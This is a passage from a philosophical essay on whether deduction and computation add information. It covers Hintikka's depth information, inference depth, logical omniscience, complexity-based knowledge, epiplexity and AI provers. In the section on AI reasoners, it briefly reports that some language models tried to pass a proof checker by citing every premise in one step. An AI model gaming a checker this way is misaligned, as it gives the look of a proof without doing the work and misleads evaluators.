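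Hintikka accepted this and thought the word "tautology" described the truths and inferences of propositional logic very well. But any sudoku can be written in propositional logic, so on his measure solving even the hardest one adds no information. The measure also assigns no information to reasoning from statements that attribute properties to things without relating the things to each other, such as Mill's syllogism about Socrates. Sequoiah-Grayson adds that Hintikka's attempt to tie the meaning of a sentence to its surface information has some consequences that contradict Hintikka's aims and others that are false.

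These objections leave Hintikka's treatment of relations partly intact, since new individuals do make proofs harder to find. But they undermine his idea that deduction is informative only where no program can settle every case. A program can settle any case in propositional logic by going through the truth table, but that doesn't help much if the table is too long.

### Reasoning with and without suppositions

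A truth table doubles in length with each extra basic statement. With 100 of them it has about 10³⁰ rows, and a computer checking a billion rows a second would need about 40 trillion years. Much better methods exist and often work well in practice, but Stephen Cook's 1971 work implies that no method is feasible in every case unless P equals NP, which nearly all specialists doubt. In *The enduring scandal of deduction*, D'Agostino and Floridi (2009) therefore apply Hintikka's complaint to his own view of propositional logic. They argue that if a measure nobody can calculate in principle is absurd, so is one nobody can calculate in practice.

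Their alternative starts from the meaning of words like "or". According to the truth table, "P or Q" is true exactly when P is true or Q is true. This doesn't carry over to the information that people have. A receptionist who hears a voice from the office that Ann and Bob share has the information that one of them is in, but she does not have the information that Ann is in or the information that Bob is. So D'Agostino and Floridi replace the truth table with rules that use only information the reasoner actually holds. The main ones are these:

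- From "A or B" and "not A", infer B.
- From "if A then B" and A, infer B. This is modus ponens.
- From "if A then B" and "not B", infer "not A".
- From "not both A and B" and A, infer "not B".
- From A and B separately, infer "A and B", and from "A and B" infer either one.
- From A, infer "A or B".

The list has no rule that uses a temporary assumption. When people reason by cases, they suppose something they don't know, work out what would follow, and then drop the supposition. D'Agostino and Floridi call the supposition virtual information, because the premises do not supply it. They compare using it to laying a triangle on top of its mirror image to show that the two match. Someone has to lift the triangle out of the plane and turn it over, and creatures who lived in the plane would have to imagine a space they had never been in.

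The depth of an inference is the number of suppositions a reasoner must have open at once. At depth 0 she may use only the rules in the list. At depth 1 she may also pick a basic statement, suppose first that it is true and then that it is false, and keep whatever follows at depth 0 in both cases. If one supposition leads to a contradiction, she may keep whatever follows from the other. At depth 2 she may make another supposition inside each of these, and so on. She can make as many suppositions as she likes one after another, since only nesting increases the depth.

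The inference about Ann and Bob has depth 1. The reasoner could infer P from "P or Q" if she knew that Bob was away, or from "P or not-Q" if she knew that he was in. She knows neither, so she can't infer P at depth 0. At depth 1, she can suppose that Bob is in, in which case "P or not-Q" gives P, and then suppose that he is away, in which case "P or Q" gives P. Since P follows in both cases, she can conclude that Ann is in the office.

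Now suppose someone tells her that Bob is in, instead of "P or Q". Her premises are Q and "if Bob is in, so is Ann", and modus ponens gives P at depth 0. The conclusion again adds 0 bits of semantic information, so depth distinguishes the two inferences but Bar-Hillel and Carnap's measure does not. The premises now carry 2 bits of semantic information instead of 1, because they leave only the case in which both are in.

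D'Agostino and Floridi regard depth-0 inferences as the truly uninformative ones, because the reasoner never has to go beyond the information she already has. These inferences can still be long. One of their examples has seven premises and takes eleven steps to reach its conclusion, all without supposing anything. By contrast, "P or not-P" has depth 1. It has no premises for the depth-0 rules to work on, so the reasoner has to suppose P and then suppose not-P.

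The computation needed to check an inference rises steeply with depth. If the premises and conclusion contain n symbols, a program can determine whether the inference works at depth 0 in about n² steps. At depth k the bound is about n^(2k+2). For 1,000 symbols, ignoring constant factors, this is a million steps at depth 0, a trillion at depth 1 and a billion billion at depth 2. These are upper bounds, and cleverer methods may need fewer steps. Each level counts as feasible because the exponent is fixed for that level. But each level leaves out some valid inferences that the next one includes, and only the whole infinite series covers all of propositional logic.

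This account meets both of Dummett's demands better than Hempel's does. The conclusion must be true if the premises are, because each rule preserves truth and the two suppositions cover every case. A person can still accept the premises and miss the conclusion, because reaching it may take more nested suppositions than she can manage. The depth of nesting an inference requires is the same whoever makes it, so it is not a fact about her psychology.

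### New individuals

Propositional logic is a small part of what mathematicians use. D'Agostino, Larese and Modgil extend the approach to first-order logic by combining suppositions with Hintikka's idea about new individuals. They imagine an urn of individuals that the reasoner knows nothing about and a box of those she has already considered. If she has the information that everything is coloured, she is ready to agree that everything in the box is coloured, and so is any one individual drawn from the urn. If she has the information that something is coloured, she knows that a search for a coloured individual would succeed.

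At depth 0, the reasoner may not bring in more individuals than she needs to understand the premises. By the paper's count, the premises about coloured arrows together involve four points. The proof needs a fifth, which she can reach only by making a supposition, and the whole proof has depth 2.

The extension also covers inferences that Hintikka's measure misses. For example, "all Greeks are human" and "all humans are mortal" entail "all Greeks are mortal". D'Agostino, Larese and Modgil give an inference of this form depth 1, because the reasoner has to suppose that an arbitrary individual is Greek. Mill's argument about Socrates is simpler. One of its premises is that he is a man, so the reasoner doesn't have to suppose anything.

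For any fixed depth, a program can determine whether a first-order conclusion follows at that depth. Every valid first-order inference has some finite depth, but no program can always calculate in advance how much depth an inference needs. Such a program could decide whether any first-order inference is valid, which Church and Turing showed to be impossible. The 2021 paper states its main results without proofs. It conjectures that depth 0 is feasible and leaves the question open for greater depths. In *Hintikka on the informativeness of logical deduction*, D'Agostino and Larese claim that the new system counts the individuals in a formula better than Hintikka did and separates more clearly the rules that introduce new ones.

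### Information or effort

Sagüillo (2014), in *Hintikka on Information and Deduction*, thinks that there is only one kind of information and that deduction never increases it. The premises rule out the same possibilities before and after anyone draws the conclusion, but the reasoner learns more about what the premises contain. Sagüillo therefore distinguishes implication, which is a relation between propositions, from inference, which is something people do. He thinks that Cohen and Nagel's puzzle comes from confusing the information in the premises with the reasoner's knowledge of it, and that talk of surface and depth information invites the same confusion.

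D'Agostino replies in effect that information is whatever reduces uncertainty, and a proof removes the uncertainty of someone who could not tell whether the conclusion follows. He also thinks that a person who understands a statement should be able to tell in practice whether she has the information that it is true. Semantic information fails this test, as the sudoku example shows.

Much of this disagreement is about the word "information". Both sides accept that the premises rule out the same cases before and after the deduction, and that the reasoner is better off for having made it. Sagüillo agrees with Hintikka that the reasoner's gain is not purely psychological. It seems reasonable to keep "semantic information" for what the premises rule out and to say that deduction increases the information a reasoner can use. It is harder to say whether depth measures that increase.

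The depth of an inference does not measure information in bits or any other unit, and D'Agostino says that a quantitative theory has yet to be developed. Epiplexity, by contrast, measures how much structure an observer with limited computing power can learn from data.

Depth does not measure effort very well either. A chain of a million applications of modus ponens would take a person weeks but has depth 0, lower than the obvious "P or not-P", which has depth 1. An engineer can also describe any fixed calculation as a network of logic gates and write a premise for each gate that defines its output in terms of its inputs. Once the inputs are fixed, the depth-0 rules give every output in turn. In this form, calculating the 87,653rd digit of π has depth 0, so by D'Agostino and Floridi's standard the result is uninformative even to somebody who has not done the calculation.

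They could answer that the list of premises is as long as the calculation, and that anyone who really held all of them could work through them with a feasible amount of computation. This is fair, but most people who wonder about the digit have only a short definition of π, not a million premises about logic gates. The depth of an inference therefore depends on how someone writes the premises down, and can be low simply because they have already written out most of the work.

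Depth is better at identifying search. Suppose a reasoner has a gate-by-gate description of multiplication and learns that two seven-digit binary numbers multiply to 8051. If she also has the numbers, 83 and 97, she can check them at depth 0. If she doesn't, she may soon get stuck using only the depth-0 rules and have to suppose values for the unknown digits. Fourteen nested suppositions, one for each digit, will always be enough, though fewer may do. Depth thus reflects part of the difference between finding an answer and checking it, which neither the bits of semantic information nor the length of the proof would show.

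The exact number also depends on the choice of rules. The basic rules do not allow a reasoner to infer P from "P or P" without a supposition. D'Agostino and Floridi deal with this by adding a special rule or by rewriting such statements beforehand, and admit that neither solution is elegant. A later version of the system lets the reasoner suppose compound statements as well as basic ones, which can lower the depth. For example, the premises "if A and B are both true, then C or D" and "if A and B are not both true, then C or D" entail "C or D". A reasoner who may suppose "A and B" as a whole needs only one supposition at a time to reach this conclusion, while one who may suppose only single letters needs two, one inside the other.

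D'Agostino and Floridi also discuss a rival definition, on which a conclusion follows at depth 0 if adding its denial to the premises produces a contradiction by the depth-0 rules. This would move the inference about Ann and Bob from depth 1 to depth 0, because if Ann is away, "P or Q" gives Q and "P or not-Q" gives not-Q. They reject the definition because it would stop people from building on their results. One conclusion might follow at depth 0 from the premises, and a second from the premises plus the first, without the second following at depth 0 from the premises alone. That is a good reason if information is something people can store and reuse, but D'Agostino and Floridi concede that someone who does not insist on this could prefer the rival definition.

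Changing the rules can therefore move an inference from one depth to another, so the difference between depth 1 and depth 2 means little. But no choice of rules would make every consequence easy to find. If P is not equal to NP, any feasible test that accepts only valid inferences will miss some valid ones, even in propositional logic.

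## Reasoners who do not see everything their beliefs imply

People miss many consequences of what they believe, but the standard logic of knowledge describes reasoners who miss none. The containment argument would work for reasoners like that.

### Logical omniscience

Epistemic logic is the formal study of knowledge and belief. In the version that Hintikka introduced in 1962, a person considers various possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be, and she knows a statement if it is true in all the worlds she considers possible. Someone in a room without windows considers some worlds where it is raining and some where it is not, so she does not know whether it is raining. Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, start from two rules that follow from this definition:

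- If she knows A and knows "if A then B", she knows B. Both statements are true in all the worlds she considers possible, so B must be true in all of them too.
- She knows every logical truth, because logical truths hold in every possible world.

Now suppose she knows two axioms, A and B, which together entail a theorem T. "If A, then if B, then T" is a logical truth, so she knows it. Since she knows A, she also knows "if B, then T", and since she knows B, she knows T. Every proof uses a finite number of axioms, so the same reasoning works for any theorem. Anyone who knows the axioms of arithmetic therefore knows everything they entail, including the prime factors of every number. Hintikka called this the problem of logical omniscience.

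A logically omniscient person already knows everything her knowledge entails, so the two senses of "contain" in the containment argument are equivalent for her. A machine could never tell her anything new by working out consequences of what she knew.

The idealisation has absurd results if taken literally. Anyone can look up the large number in an RSA public key, so a logically omniscient eavesdropper would know its factors and could read every message encrypted with that key. Halpern and Pucella point out that people who study security need to reason about adversaries who can't do this. According to Aaronson, the philosopher Robert Stalnaker noted that the idealisation also leaves no room for thinking about facts one already knows, which is most of what philosophers do.

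### Stalnaker's divided belief states

Stalnaker has nevertheless defended the idealisation. In *Inquiry* (1984), he treats beliefs as part of the explanation of what people do. To believe something is, roughly, to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if the belief were true. A driver who believes a bridge is closed to all vehicles will not try to take a blue van across it. In that sense she believes it is closed to blue vans, even if she has never thought about them. On this view, people believe the consequences of their beliefs without having to reason their way to them, because beliefs are about how the world is.

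To explain why people still miss consequences, Stalnaker suggests that one person can have several belief states that guide different parts of her behaviour. Suppose a woman knows that the library shuts at five on Fridays and that today is Friday, but sets off for the library at half past five. One belief state guides her when she talks about opening hours, and another when she writes the date on a form. She believes everything that each state entails, but she has not combined the two. On this account, deduction consists largely of combining belief states.

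This works well for the library but less well for mathematics. "8051 = 83 × 97" is true in every possible world, so no belief state can leave it open. Stalnaker replies that someone who doesn't know the factors doesn't know that the sentence expresses a truth, so her ignorance is about the sentence. But she knows what the digits and the multiplication sign mean, and these facts entail that the sentence is true. Stalnaker must therefore say that her knowledge of arithmetic is divided too. That may be right, but it doesn't explain why she can combine the parts in a minute when she multiplies 83 by 97 and may take far longer to find the factors of 8051.

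### Four ways to remove omniscience

Halpern and Pucella compare four ways of changing the standard theory. A student who can multiply might try to factor 8051 by dividing it by every prime below 50, find no divisor, and still not know whether the number is prime.

The syntactic approach represents her knowledge as a list of sentences. The list includes "8051 is odd" but not "8051 = 83 × 97". This is accurate, but it doesn't explain why she knows one and not the other, because the modeler has to know what she knows before writing the list.

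Awareness models keep the possible worlds and add a condition. A student knows a statement only if it is true in all the worlds she considers possible and she is also aware of it. "8051 = 83 × 97" is true in all those worlds, so the model has to attribute her ignorance of it to a lack of awareness. This suits people who lack a concept, such as a general who cannot imagine one of the possible outcomes of an attack, but the student understands the equation. We could say that she is "aware" only of what she has worked out, but then the model needs a list of what she has worked out. Halpern and Pucella still find awareness useful when the method does not matter, as when someone only wants to know whether an eavesdropper has decrypted a message.

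On the algorithmic approach, a person has a procedure that returns "yes", "no" or "?" for any statement, and she knows the statements for which it returns "yes". This works well in computer security, where an analyst can specify that an eavesdropper can take messages apart and use any keys she has, but can't break a cipher. It gives a strange result for the student. Her search by trial division returns "?" for "8051 is not prime". If her procedure also multiplies out any product she is given, it returns "yes" for "8051 = 83 × 97". She then knows the equation but not that 8051 isn't prime, even though this follows immediately from the equation.

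Stalnaker raised a similar problem in a passage that Aaronson quotes. Most people can quickly confirm that 43 × 37 = 1591 but would struggle if asked for the prime factors of 1591, even though both answers have the same content. Stalnaker asks whether such a person knows the factors, given that we want to describe what she knows even when nobody is asking.

In impossible-worlds models, people can consider worlds that could not exist. The student considers one world in which 8051 is prime and another in which it isn't, and only the second is possible. Halpern and Pucella think this is the most natural description of someone who wonders whether a number is prime. They build the worlds by leaving out the details of multiplication. If the student cares about ten numbers, she starts with 1,024 worlds, one for every way of labelling the numbers "prime" or "composite". She crosses out the worlds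 that a simple test shows to be impossible, then crosses out more as she calculates, until only one is left. Hintikka's surface information works similarly.

All four approaches can describe someone who knows any finite set of statements and nothing else, as long as she does not have to consider any genuinely possible world. So no law of knowledge holds in every such model. For example, someone may know "A and B" without knowing A. If awareness and impossible-worlds models must include at least one genuinely possible world, she can no longer know statements that contradict each other, but she can still know "A and B" without knowing A. The approaches also differ once people assign probabilities to statements they have not proved.

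### Trivial consequences

A theory of limited reasoners should allow for people who miss hard consequences of their beliefs, such as whether P equals NP, but still draw some easy ones. Skipper and Bjerring, in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, give the example of an employee who wants a pay rise. He knows that his boss is in a generous mood only if she cycled to work. He sees no bicycle in the rack, so he decides to ask another day.

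Impossible worlds make it hard to model people who miss some consequences of their beliefs but still draw the simple ones. Some philosophers require these worlds to obey a logic weaker than the usual one. But then people know everything that follows in the weaker logic, which Skipper and Bjerring regard as another idealisation, since nobody can reason without limit in any logic. Other philosophers place no restrictions on the worlds, in which case the employee may fail to draw even his simple conclusion.

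Even the weaker claim that people know all the trivial consequences of what they know is too strong, because a long series of trivial steps can prove a hard theorem. Lean checks Alpöge's enormous proof of the Riemann hypothesis by breaking it into very simple steps. If people knew every trivial consequence of what they knew, anyone who knew the axioms would have known the result of the first step, then the result of the second, and so on to the end, so they would have known that the hypothesis was true before Alpöge started.

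It is also hard to say which consequences are trivial. Aaronson points out that how quickly people can see that something is true has little to do with whether they have seen it before. Most people have come across 91 as an example of a number that is not prime, but may need a moment to remember it. They have probably never thought about 83,190, but they can see immediately that it is not prime because it ends in 0.

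Skipper and Bjerring respond by placing few restrictions on what people believe at a given moment. They use logic instead to describe what someone can infer with limited mental resources. Solaki (2021), in *Logical Models for Bounded Reasoners*, similarly models each step of reasoning as using up some effort, so a person can continue only until her resources run out. She is competent because she can take any easy step, but she is not omniscient because she runs out of resources before she can finish a very long series of steps.

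Solaki also applies this to groups. In standard epistemic logic, a group has "distributed knowledge" of whatever follows from its members' combined knowledge. By this definition, specialists had distributed knowledge of a linear-time spanning tree algorithm long before anyone found one. On her account, a group has to communicate and reason before it actually knows such things, and both take effort.

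Budgets avoid the need for a sharp line between trivial and non-trivial consequences, but someone must decide how much of the budget each step uses. Solaki looks to experiments on human reasoning for guidance. A more serious problem is that counting steps measures how long a derivation is rather than how hard it is to find. The student has enough budget to multiply 83 by 97, but no reason to try that pair. Thomason (2016), in *Remarks on the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, makes a related point about the word "can". A program that picks two primes at random "can" factor the product of two large primes in one step, if it happens to pick the right ones. He thinks that equally convincing objections apply to every approach so far and that nobody is close to an adequate theory.

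### Knowing and feasible computation

Aaronson suggests that computational complexity can help, and starts with a puzzle about large primes. In 2011 the largest known prime was 2^43112609 − 1, which has about 13 million digits. It seems easy to beat this record by naming "the first prime larger than 2^43112609 − 1". The phrase describes exactly one number, and anyone could write a program guaranteed to find it, because there is always a prime between a number and its double. But few people would say we know this prime.

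Aaronson thinks the difference lies in how quickly we can produce the numbers. We have a feasible method for writing out 2^k − 1 for any k, since in binary it is k ones in a row. Nobody knows a feasible method that provably finds the next prime after it. Mathematicians conjecture that the gaps between primes are small enough for a short search to succeed. If someone proved this, that prime would count as known by Aaronson's standard, even before anyone had written out its digits.

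He concludes more generally that knowing a fact often depends on knowing how to answer questions of a certain kind in a reasonable time. Someone who asks whether you know Spanish, for example, is asking about a general ability rather than a particular sentence. The question "Does 83 × 97 equal 8051?" belongs to an infinite family of questions about products, all of which the student has a feasible method for answering. "What are the prime factors of 8051?" belongs to a family for which nobody knows a feasible method. She can therefore know how to answer the first question but not the second, even though the answers have the same content.

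Under this approach, people can also know all the consequences of some rules without knowing everything. In 1965 Alan Cobham listed a few rules that generate exactly the functions a computer can feasibly calculate. One rule is that if f and g are feasible to compute, so is the result of applying f to the output of g. Someone could have the ability to compute every function these rules generate and still be unable to factor large numbers, unless factoring turns out to be feasible.

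No feasible method plays chess perfectly on boards of every size. But an ordinary board has 64 squares, so perfect play on it would take a fixed number of steps, perhaps 10⁶⁰. Complexity theory counts any fixed number of steps as feasible, which implies that anyone who knows the rules should know how to play perfectly. Aaronson replies that how a problem's difficulty grows with its size is usually a good guide to what is hard in practice. That is a reasonable rule of thumb, but relying on it means that complexity theory does not by itself explain why nobody can play perfect chess on an ordinary board.

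The same objection applies to individual theorems. The exponent of matrix multiplication is a single number, and a program that just prints "9/4" gives it instantly. Anyone could have written that program in 1970, but nobody would have had a reason to trust it. We can explain what people lacked only by treating the question as part of a larger family, such as Gödel's question of whether a statement has a proof of a given length. Having a proof matters because proofs seem much harder to find than to check.

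However, each question belongs to many families. "Is 432,150 composite?" is hard for people if they treat it as a question about large numbers in general and easy if they treat it as a question about numbers ending in 0. Aaronson answers that what matters is whether someone has a fast method for at least one such family and recognises that the question belongs to it. This seems right, but recognising that a question belongs to an easy family can take a lot of reasoning. Aaronson accepts that complexity theory is far from a full account of knowledge. It helps most with families of questions that can grow without limit.

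### AI systems as bounded reasoners

AI systems miss consequences too, and sometimes write down inferences that they can recognise as invalid. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, tested 24 language models on the PROOFGRID reasoning tasks. One task has 300 problems in propositional logic, each with premises that entail its conclusion. Some encode the fact that three colours are not enough to colour the points of a certain network so that connected points always differ.

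The models had to prove each conclusion in steps. At each step they wrote a statement and cited up to five earlier ones that were supposed to entail it, and a program checked whether they did. The limit of five was necessary because OpenAI's models had tried to prove conclusions in one step by citing all the premises.

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved the most problems, 72%, followed by GPT-5.2 with 53%. Sixteen of the models solved 22% or less. On one problem where the conclusion did follow, GPT-5.2 replied that no proof existed and gave a supposed counterexample, a mistake that a logically omniscient reasoner could not have made.

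As with factoring, a good method made some problems much easier. In more than a dozen of the 70 colouring problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro worked out from the formulas alone that the problem described a network. In one case it found four points that were all connected to each other, so three colours were not enough to give every connected pair different colours. Models did much worse when they had to discover a hidden fact about counting, and no model solved as many as 40% of the problems in one such group.

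Arkoudas and Batzoglou then tested nine leading models on invalid steps from their own proofs. They took one invalid step from each proof that contained any and asked the model that had written it whether the conclusion followed. In all 928 cases the model answered that it did not. The models also rated these questions as easy, with averages between 1.15 and 1.74 on a scale from 1 to 5. For instance, GPT-5.2 had inferred A15 from "A16 or A15". When asked about this step alone, it correctly answered that A16 might be true and A15 false.

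Every step in this experiment was invalid, so a model that rejected everything would also have scored 100%. But the models also gave suitable counterexamples, which is good evidence that they could tell what was wrong. The number of proofs with an invalid step ranged from 58 out of 300 (19%) for GPT-5.2 to 161 (54%) for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Arkoudas and Batzoglou also convert these counts into an index and treat it as a probability, which gives nearly 40% for GPT-5.2. This is too high, because the index's logarithmic scale exaggerates small shares.

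These results are hard to fit into any theory on which a reasoner either knows something or doesn't. The algorithmic approach would need one procedure for a model writing a proof and another for the same model answering a short question. Stalnaker's divided belief states seem closer, since the model does not use in one setting an ability it has in another. But each of his belief states is free of contradictions, whereas a model that infers A15 from "A16 or A15" is making a plain mistake. People also make slips in long calculations that they would notice at once on a second look, although Arkoudas and Batzoglou think a competent mathematician would rarely make mistakes this elementary.

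Developers can use a model's ability to recognise bad steps. *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* (2026) describes a small component added to a model. The component accepts or rejects each step before the model continues. The researchers trained it to reject the step after which the model became unlikely to reach the right answer. Across three models and five mathematical tests, average accuracy rose by 5.4 to 10.1 percentage points, and the models produced only 21% to 40% more text.

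Models newer than those in the PROOFGRID experiment also do very well on formal proofs. By 29 October 2026, four systems had perfect scores on Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026), a set of graduate-level problems. Lean checks every proof, as Epoch AI explains. Finding the proofs still took computation. Claude Sonnet 5.5, one of the four, used about 420,000 tokens per problem.

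## Whether computation can create information

A bounded reasoner has to compute before she can use what her premises entail. Yet in the standard mathematical theories of information, computation never adds information, and defenders of the containment argument can cite theorems that seem to prove this.

### Theorems about processing

In Shannon's theory, the mutual information I(X;W) is the average number of bits by which learning X reduces someone's uncertainty about W. Suppose W is a fair coin toss and X is the report of a witness who is right nine times out of ten. Uncertainty about the toss is 1 bit before the report and about 0.47 bits afterwards, so I(X;W) is about 0.53 bits.

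Now let Y be anything that someone works out from X without looking at the coin. The data processing inequality is the theorem that

I(Y;W) ≤ I(X;W).

A detective's analysis of the witness's report cannot carry more than 0.53 bits of information about the toss, however clever it is. In the containment argument, W is the world, X is the training data and Y is what the AI system produces. Entropy is the average number of bits it takes to record an outcome. By a related theorem, a deterministic program's output never has more entropy than its input. A fixed set of axioms has zero entropy, and so does every theorem that such a program derives from it.

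Kolmogorov complexity measures the information in a single string without using probabilities. It is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the string and then stops. Most strings of a million bits have a complexity close to a million, because there are not enough short programs to print them all. The first million digits of π have a far lower complexity, since a short program can calculate them. In general, if a program f turns x into f(x), then K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c, where K is the complexity and c is a fixed constant. A program could list a trillion theorems of arithmetic by trying proofs in order. The complexity of the list would exceed that of the program by only about 40 bits, enough to record where to stop.

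These theorems are correct, but they describe an observer with unlimited computing power, who is in effect logically omniscient. Once such an observer knows the product of two primes, she gives the right factors a probability of 1, so she learns nothing by factoring it. Kolmogorov complexity likewise puts no limit on running time, so a program that needs a trillion years counts the same as one that needs a second.

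### An observer with a time limit

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, define information for an observer who has only T steps of computation. They start from the idea that the best explanation of some data is the one that gives the shortest total description. The observer first writes a program P that assigns a probability to every possible version of the data. She then writes a code that picks out the actual data, using short codes for likely data and long ones for unlikely data. The average total length is

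|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where X is the data, |P| is the length of the program in bits and E means the average. Among the programs that run within T steps, one gives the shortest total. The length of that program is the epiplexity of the data, and the average length of the code is their time-bounded entropy. Roughly speaking, epiplexity is the structure that the observer can learn, and time-bounded entropy is whatever still looks random to her.

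A record of a million coin tosses has a million bits of time-bounded entropy but almost no epiplexity, since a short program can give every sequence the same probability. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 has very little of either. English text has a lot of both, because a good model of English has to include much grammar and general knowledge and still can't predict exactly what a writer will say next.

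With these definitions, a deterministic program can increase information. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a much longer string that no feasible test can distinguish from coin tosses with more than a negligible advantage ε. Nobody has proved that such generators exist, but modern cryptography relies on them. Finzi and colleagues prove that, if they exist, stretching k random bits to n bits produces more than n − 2 − nε bits of time-bounded entropy for any feasible observer. The Shannon entropy is still k, because the seed determines the whole string. A 256-bit seed stretched to a million bits would therefore look to a feasible observer like nearly a million bits of information.

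The proof turns any feasible model that predicts the generator's output fairly well into a feasible test for telling that output from coin tosses. Call a string suspicious if the model gives it at least 1,024 times the probability it would have under coin tossing. Probabilities add up to 1, so at most one string in 1,024 can be suspicious. If the generator produced suspicious strings noticeably more often than that, checking for them would be such a test, but by the definition of the generator, no feasible test exists. The same reasoning works for every other threshold, so no feasible model can save more than about two bits on average.

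This refutes the idea that deterministic processing can never add information for anyone. But the added information is random, and few people would call a million unpredictable bits a discovery. Finzi and colleagues also prove that the output has almost no epiplexity. They have no comparable theorem about short programs that create structure. They show that some data have epiplexity of at least about log n, again assuming secure cryptography. That is only about 20 bits for a million bits of data, ignoring constant factors, and the program that produces such data has a long key built into it. Their evidence that simple rules can create a lot of learnable structure comes from examples and experiments.

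### AlphaZero

One of these examples is AlphaZero, a program that its developers described in 2018. It learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, using the rules but no human games, and became better than any person. The rules and the learning procedure are short, so by Kolmogorov's measure the trained network contains very little information beyond the random numbers used in training. But the network takes up megabytes, and researchers have used it to learn about openings, tactics and the value of pieces in different positions.

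Finzi and colleagues think the puzzle comes from assuming unlimited computation. A chess player with unlimited time would need to know only the rules, because she could follow every line of play to the end and choose the best move. A player with a few minutes also needs to know what strong positions look like. AlphaZero's developers used thousands of hours of computing on specialised chips to train a network that can recognise such positions. This explanation is convincing, but the size of the network doesn't measure its epiplexity, because counting the bits that store a network can greatly overestimate how much it has learned.

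### Measuring structure with loss curves

Nobody can search through all possible programs to find the best one, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks and estimate epiplexity from how the networks learn. A model's loss on a token is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability it gave that token before seeing it. The simplest estimate takes the loss on each token during training, subtracts the finished model's loss, and adds up the differences. On a graph of loss against the number of training tokens, this is the area under the curve and above its final level.

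Suppose the loss falls steadily from 5 bits per token to 3 over a million tokens and then stays at 3. The area between the loss curve and its final level is a triangle, which gives an estimate of a million bits. The estimate is zero for coin tosses, because the loss never falls, and small for very simple data, because the loss falls almost at once.

This method is crude because it subtracts one upper estimate from another, so the result could be too high or too low. It also does not guarantee that a program of the estimated length would run within the time limit. In a more rigorous method, a "student" model learns from text that a "teacher" model generates, and the researchers count the bits needed to specify that text to someone who already has the student. The rigorous method takes 2 to 10 times as long. The simple method usually gives values several times higher, but the two mostly rank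 data in the same order of epiplexity.

Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells that each have the value 0 or 1. At every step, a rule gives each cell a new value that depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations of values, so there are 2⁸, or 256, possible rules. The researchers started from random rows of 64 cells and ran a rule for 48 steps. They then trained language models to predict the final row from the first, using 100 million tokens of data for each rule.

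- Under rule 15, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value, so the pattern slides to the right and flips. The models learned this quickly, and both epiplexity and time-bounded entropy were low.
- Under rule 30, a cell with a 0 on its left becomes 1 if either it or its right neighbour is 1, and otherwise becomes 0. A cell with a 1 on its left does the reverse. The models made no progress, so time-bounded entropy was as high as it could be and there was no epiplexity.
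- Rule 54 produces patterns that travel along the row and collide in regular ways. The models kept improving slowly, and epiplexity was high, with a moderate amount of time-bounded entropy.

The three programs are almost identical and do the same amount of computing, so neither the length of a program nor its running time determines how much structure it creates.

A model can also learn methods that were not used to produce its training data. In another experiment, the researchers ran rule 30 for four steps on 32 cells and hid h of the starting cells from the model. To predict the result as well as possible, the model had to infer what the hidden cells could have been. Its loss eventually fell to h bits, the lowest level possible, but the computation required grew exponentially with h. Estimated epiplexity rose as well. The program that produced the data only ran forwards, but the model had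 learned to reason backwards. Finzi and colleagues compare this to a murder mystery, where the author can choose the murderer first but the reader has to work out who it was. This counts against the view that a system trained to predict data can at best learn to imitate the process that produced them.

Finzi and colleagues also measured ordinary data, with a budget of 6 × 10¹⁸ operations. Internet text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess games and then small photographs. The photographs had the most information in total, but more than 99% of it was random, such as the exact values of pixels. Epiplexity was higher when each chess game's final position came before its moves than when it came after them. Models trained on this harder order were about as good at chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which side was ahead. This is some evidence that epiplexity reflects something useful,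 though they stress that high epiplexity does not guarantee better results on any particular task.

### Structure, truth and the outside world

Epiplexity does not measure truth. A model trained on the planetary tables of Earth-centred astronomy would have a lot to learn, because the tables came from an elaborate system of circles. Epiplexity does not measure justification either, since a model can learn the structure of some data without anyone having a good reason to believe the claims in them. It is also not much use for single theorems, because the epiplexity of any data is at most slightly more than their length. For example, "9/4" is three characters long, however much work it took to find the exponent of matrix multiplication.

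Epiplexity can fall when an observer gets more computing power. In another experiment with rule 54, models with small computing budgets had to learn about the travelling patterns to predict the final row. Above a certain budget, a model that worked through the steps one at a time did better, and estimated epiplexity dropped abruptly, probably because this model had to learn little more than the rule. The structure that computation creates therefore depends on the observer. This fits the compromise view of deduction, in which a proof leaves the semantic information in the premises unchanged but increases what a limited reasoner can use.

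The data processing inequality still holds for facts about the outside world. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier calculated from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus that there must be another planet, and astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of the place he gave. Astronomers already had the observations, but they could not use them to find a planet until someone did the calculation. So people can learn a great deal about the world through computation, but they can't get more information from the observations than the observations contain. For example, no calculation from the orbit of Uranus would have shown that Neptune is blue.

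Neuroskeptic (2026), a neuroscientist who blogs under that pseudonym, makes a similar point in *What The AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Means for Science*. Neuroskeptic notes that scientists have no equivalent of Lean, because they need data and can never have perfect confidence in them. Neuroskeptic expects physics to benefit quickly, because so much of it depends on getting the mathematics right, but says the obstacle to progress in biology and the social sciences is "almost never a lack of mathematical proofs". That seems right about proofs, but computing could still do a lot for biology, since biologists may not yet have worked out everything important that their data imply, just as astronomers hadn't before 1846.

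### Gödel's question and the case for inherent difficulty

Mathematicians are not missing any observations, so their main obstacle is the work of finding proofs. In his 1956 letter to von Neumann, Gödel considered how many steps the best possible machine would need to determine whether a statement has a proof of length n. He defined φ(n) as the number of steps for the hardest statement. He thought φ(n) might well grow only in proportion to n or n², because people had found equally large improvements on trial and error for other problems. Growth that slow would mean that P equals NP.

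Because φ(n) depends on the hardest statement of each length, it could be enormous even if nearly every statement that mathematicians care about were easy to settle. Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, nevertheless argue from the general difficulty of finding proofs to the difficulty of open questions. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Finding proofs is a central goal of mathematics, and its difficulty is roughly that of a general computational problem, which is to determine whether a given statement is provable from given axioms.
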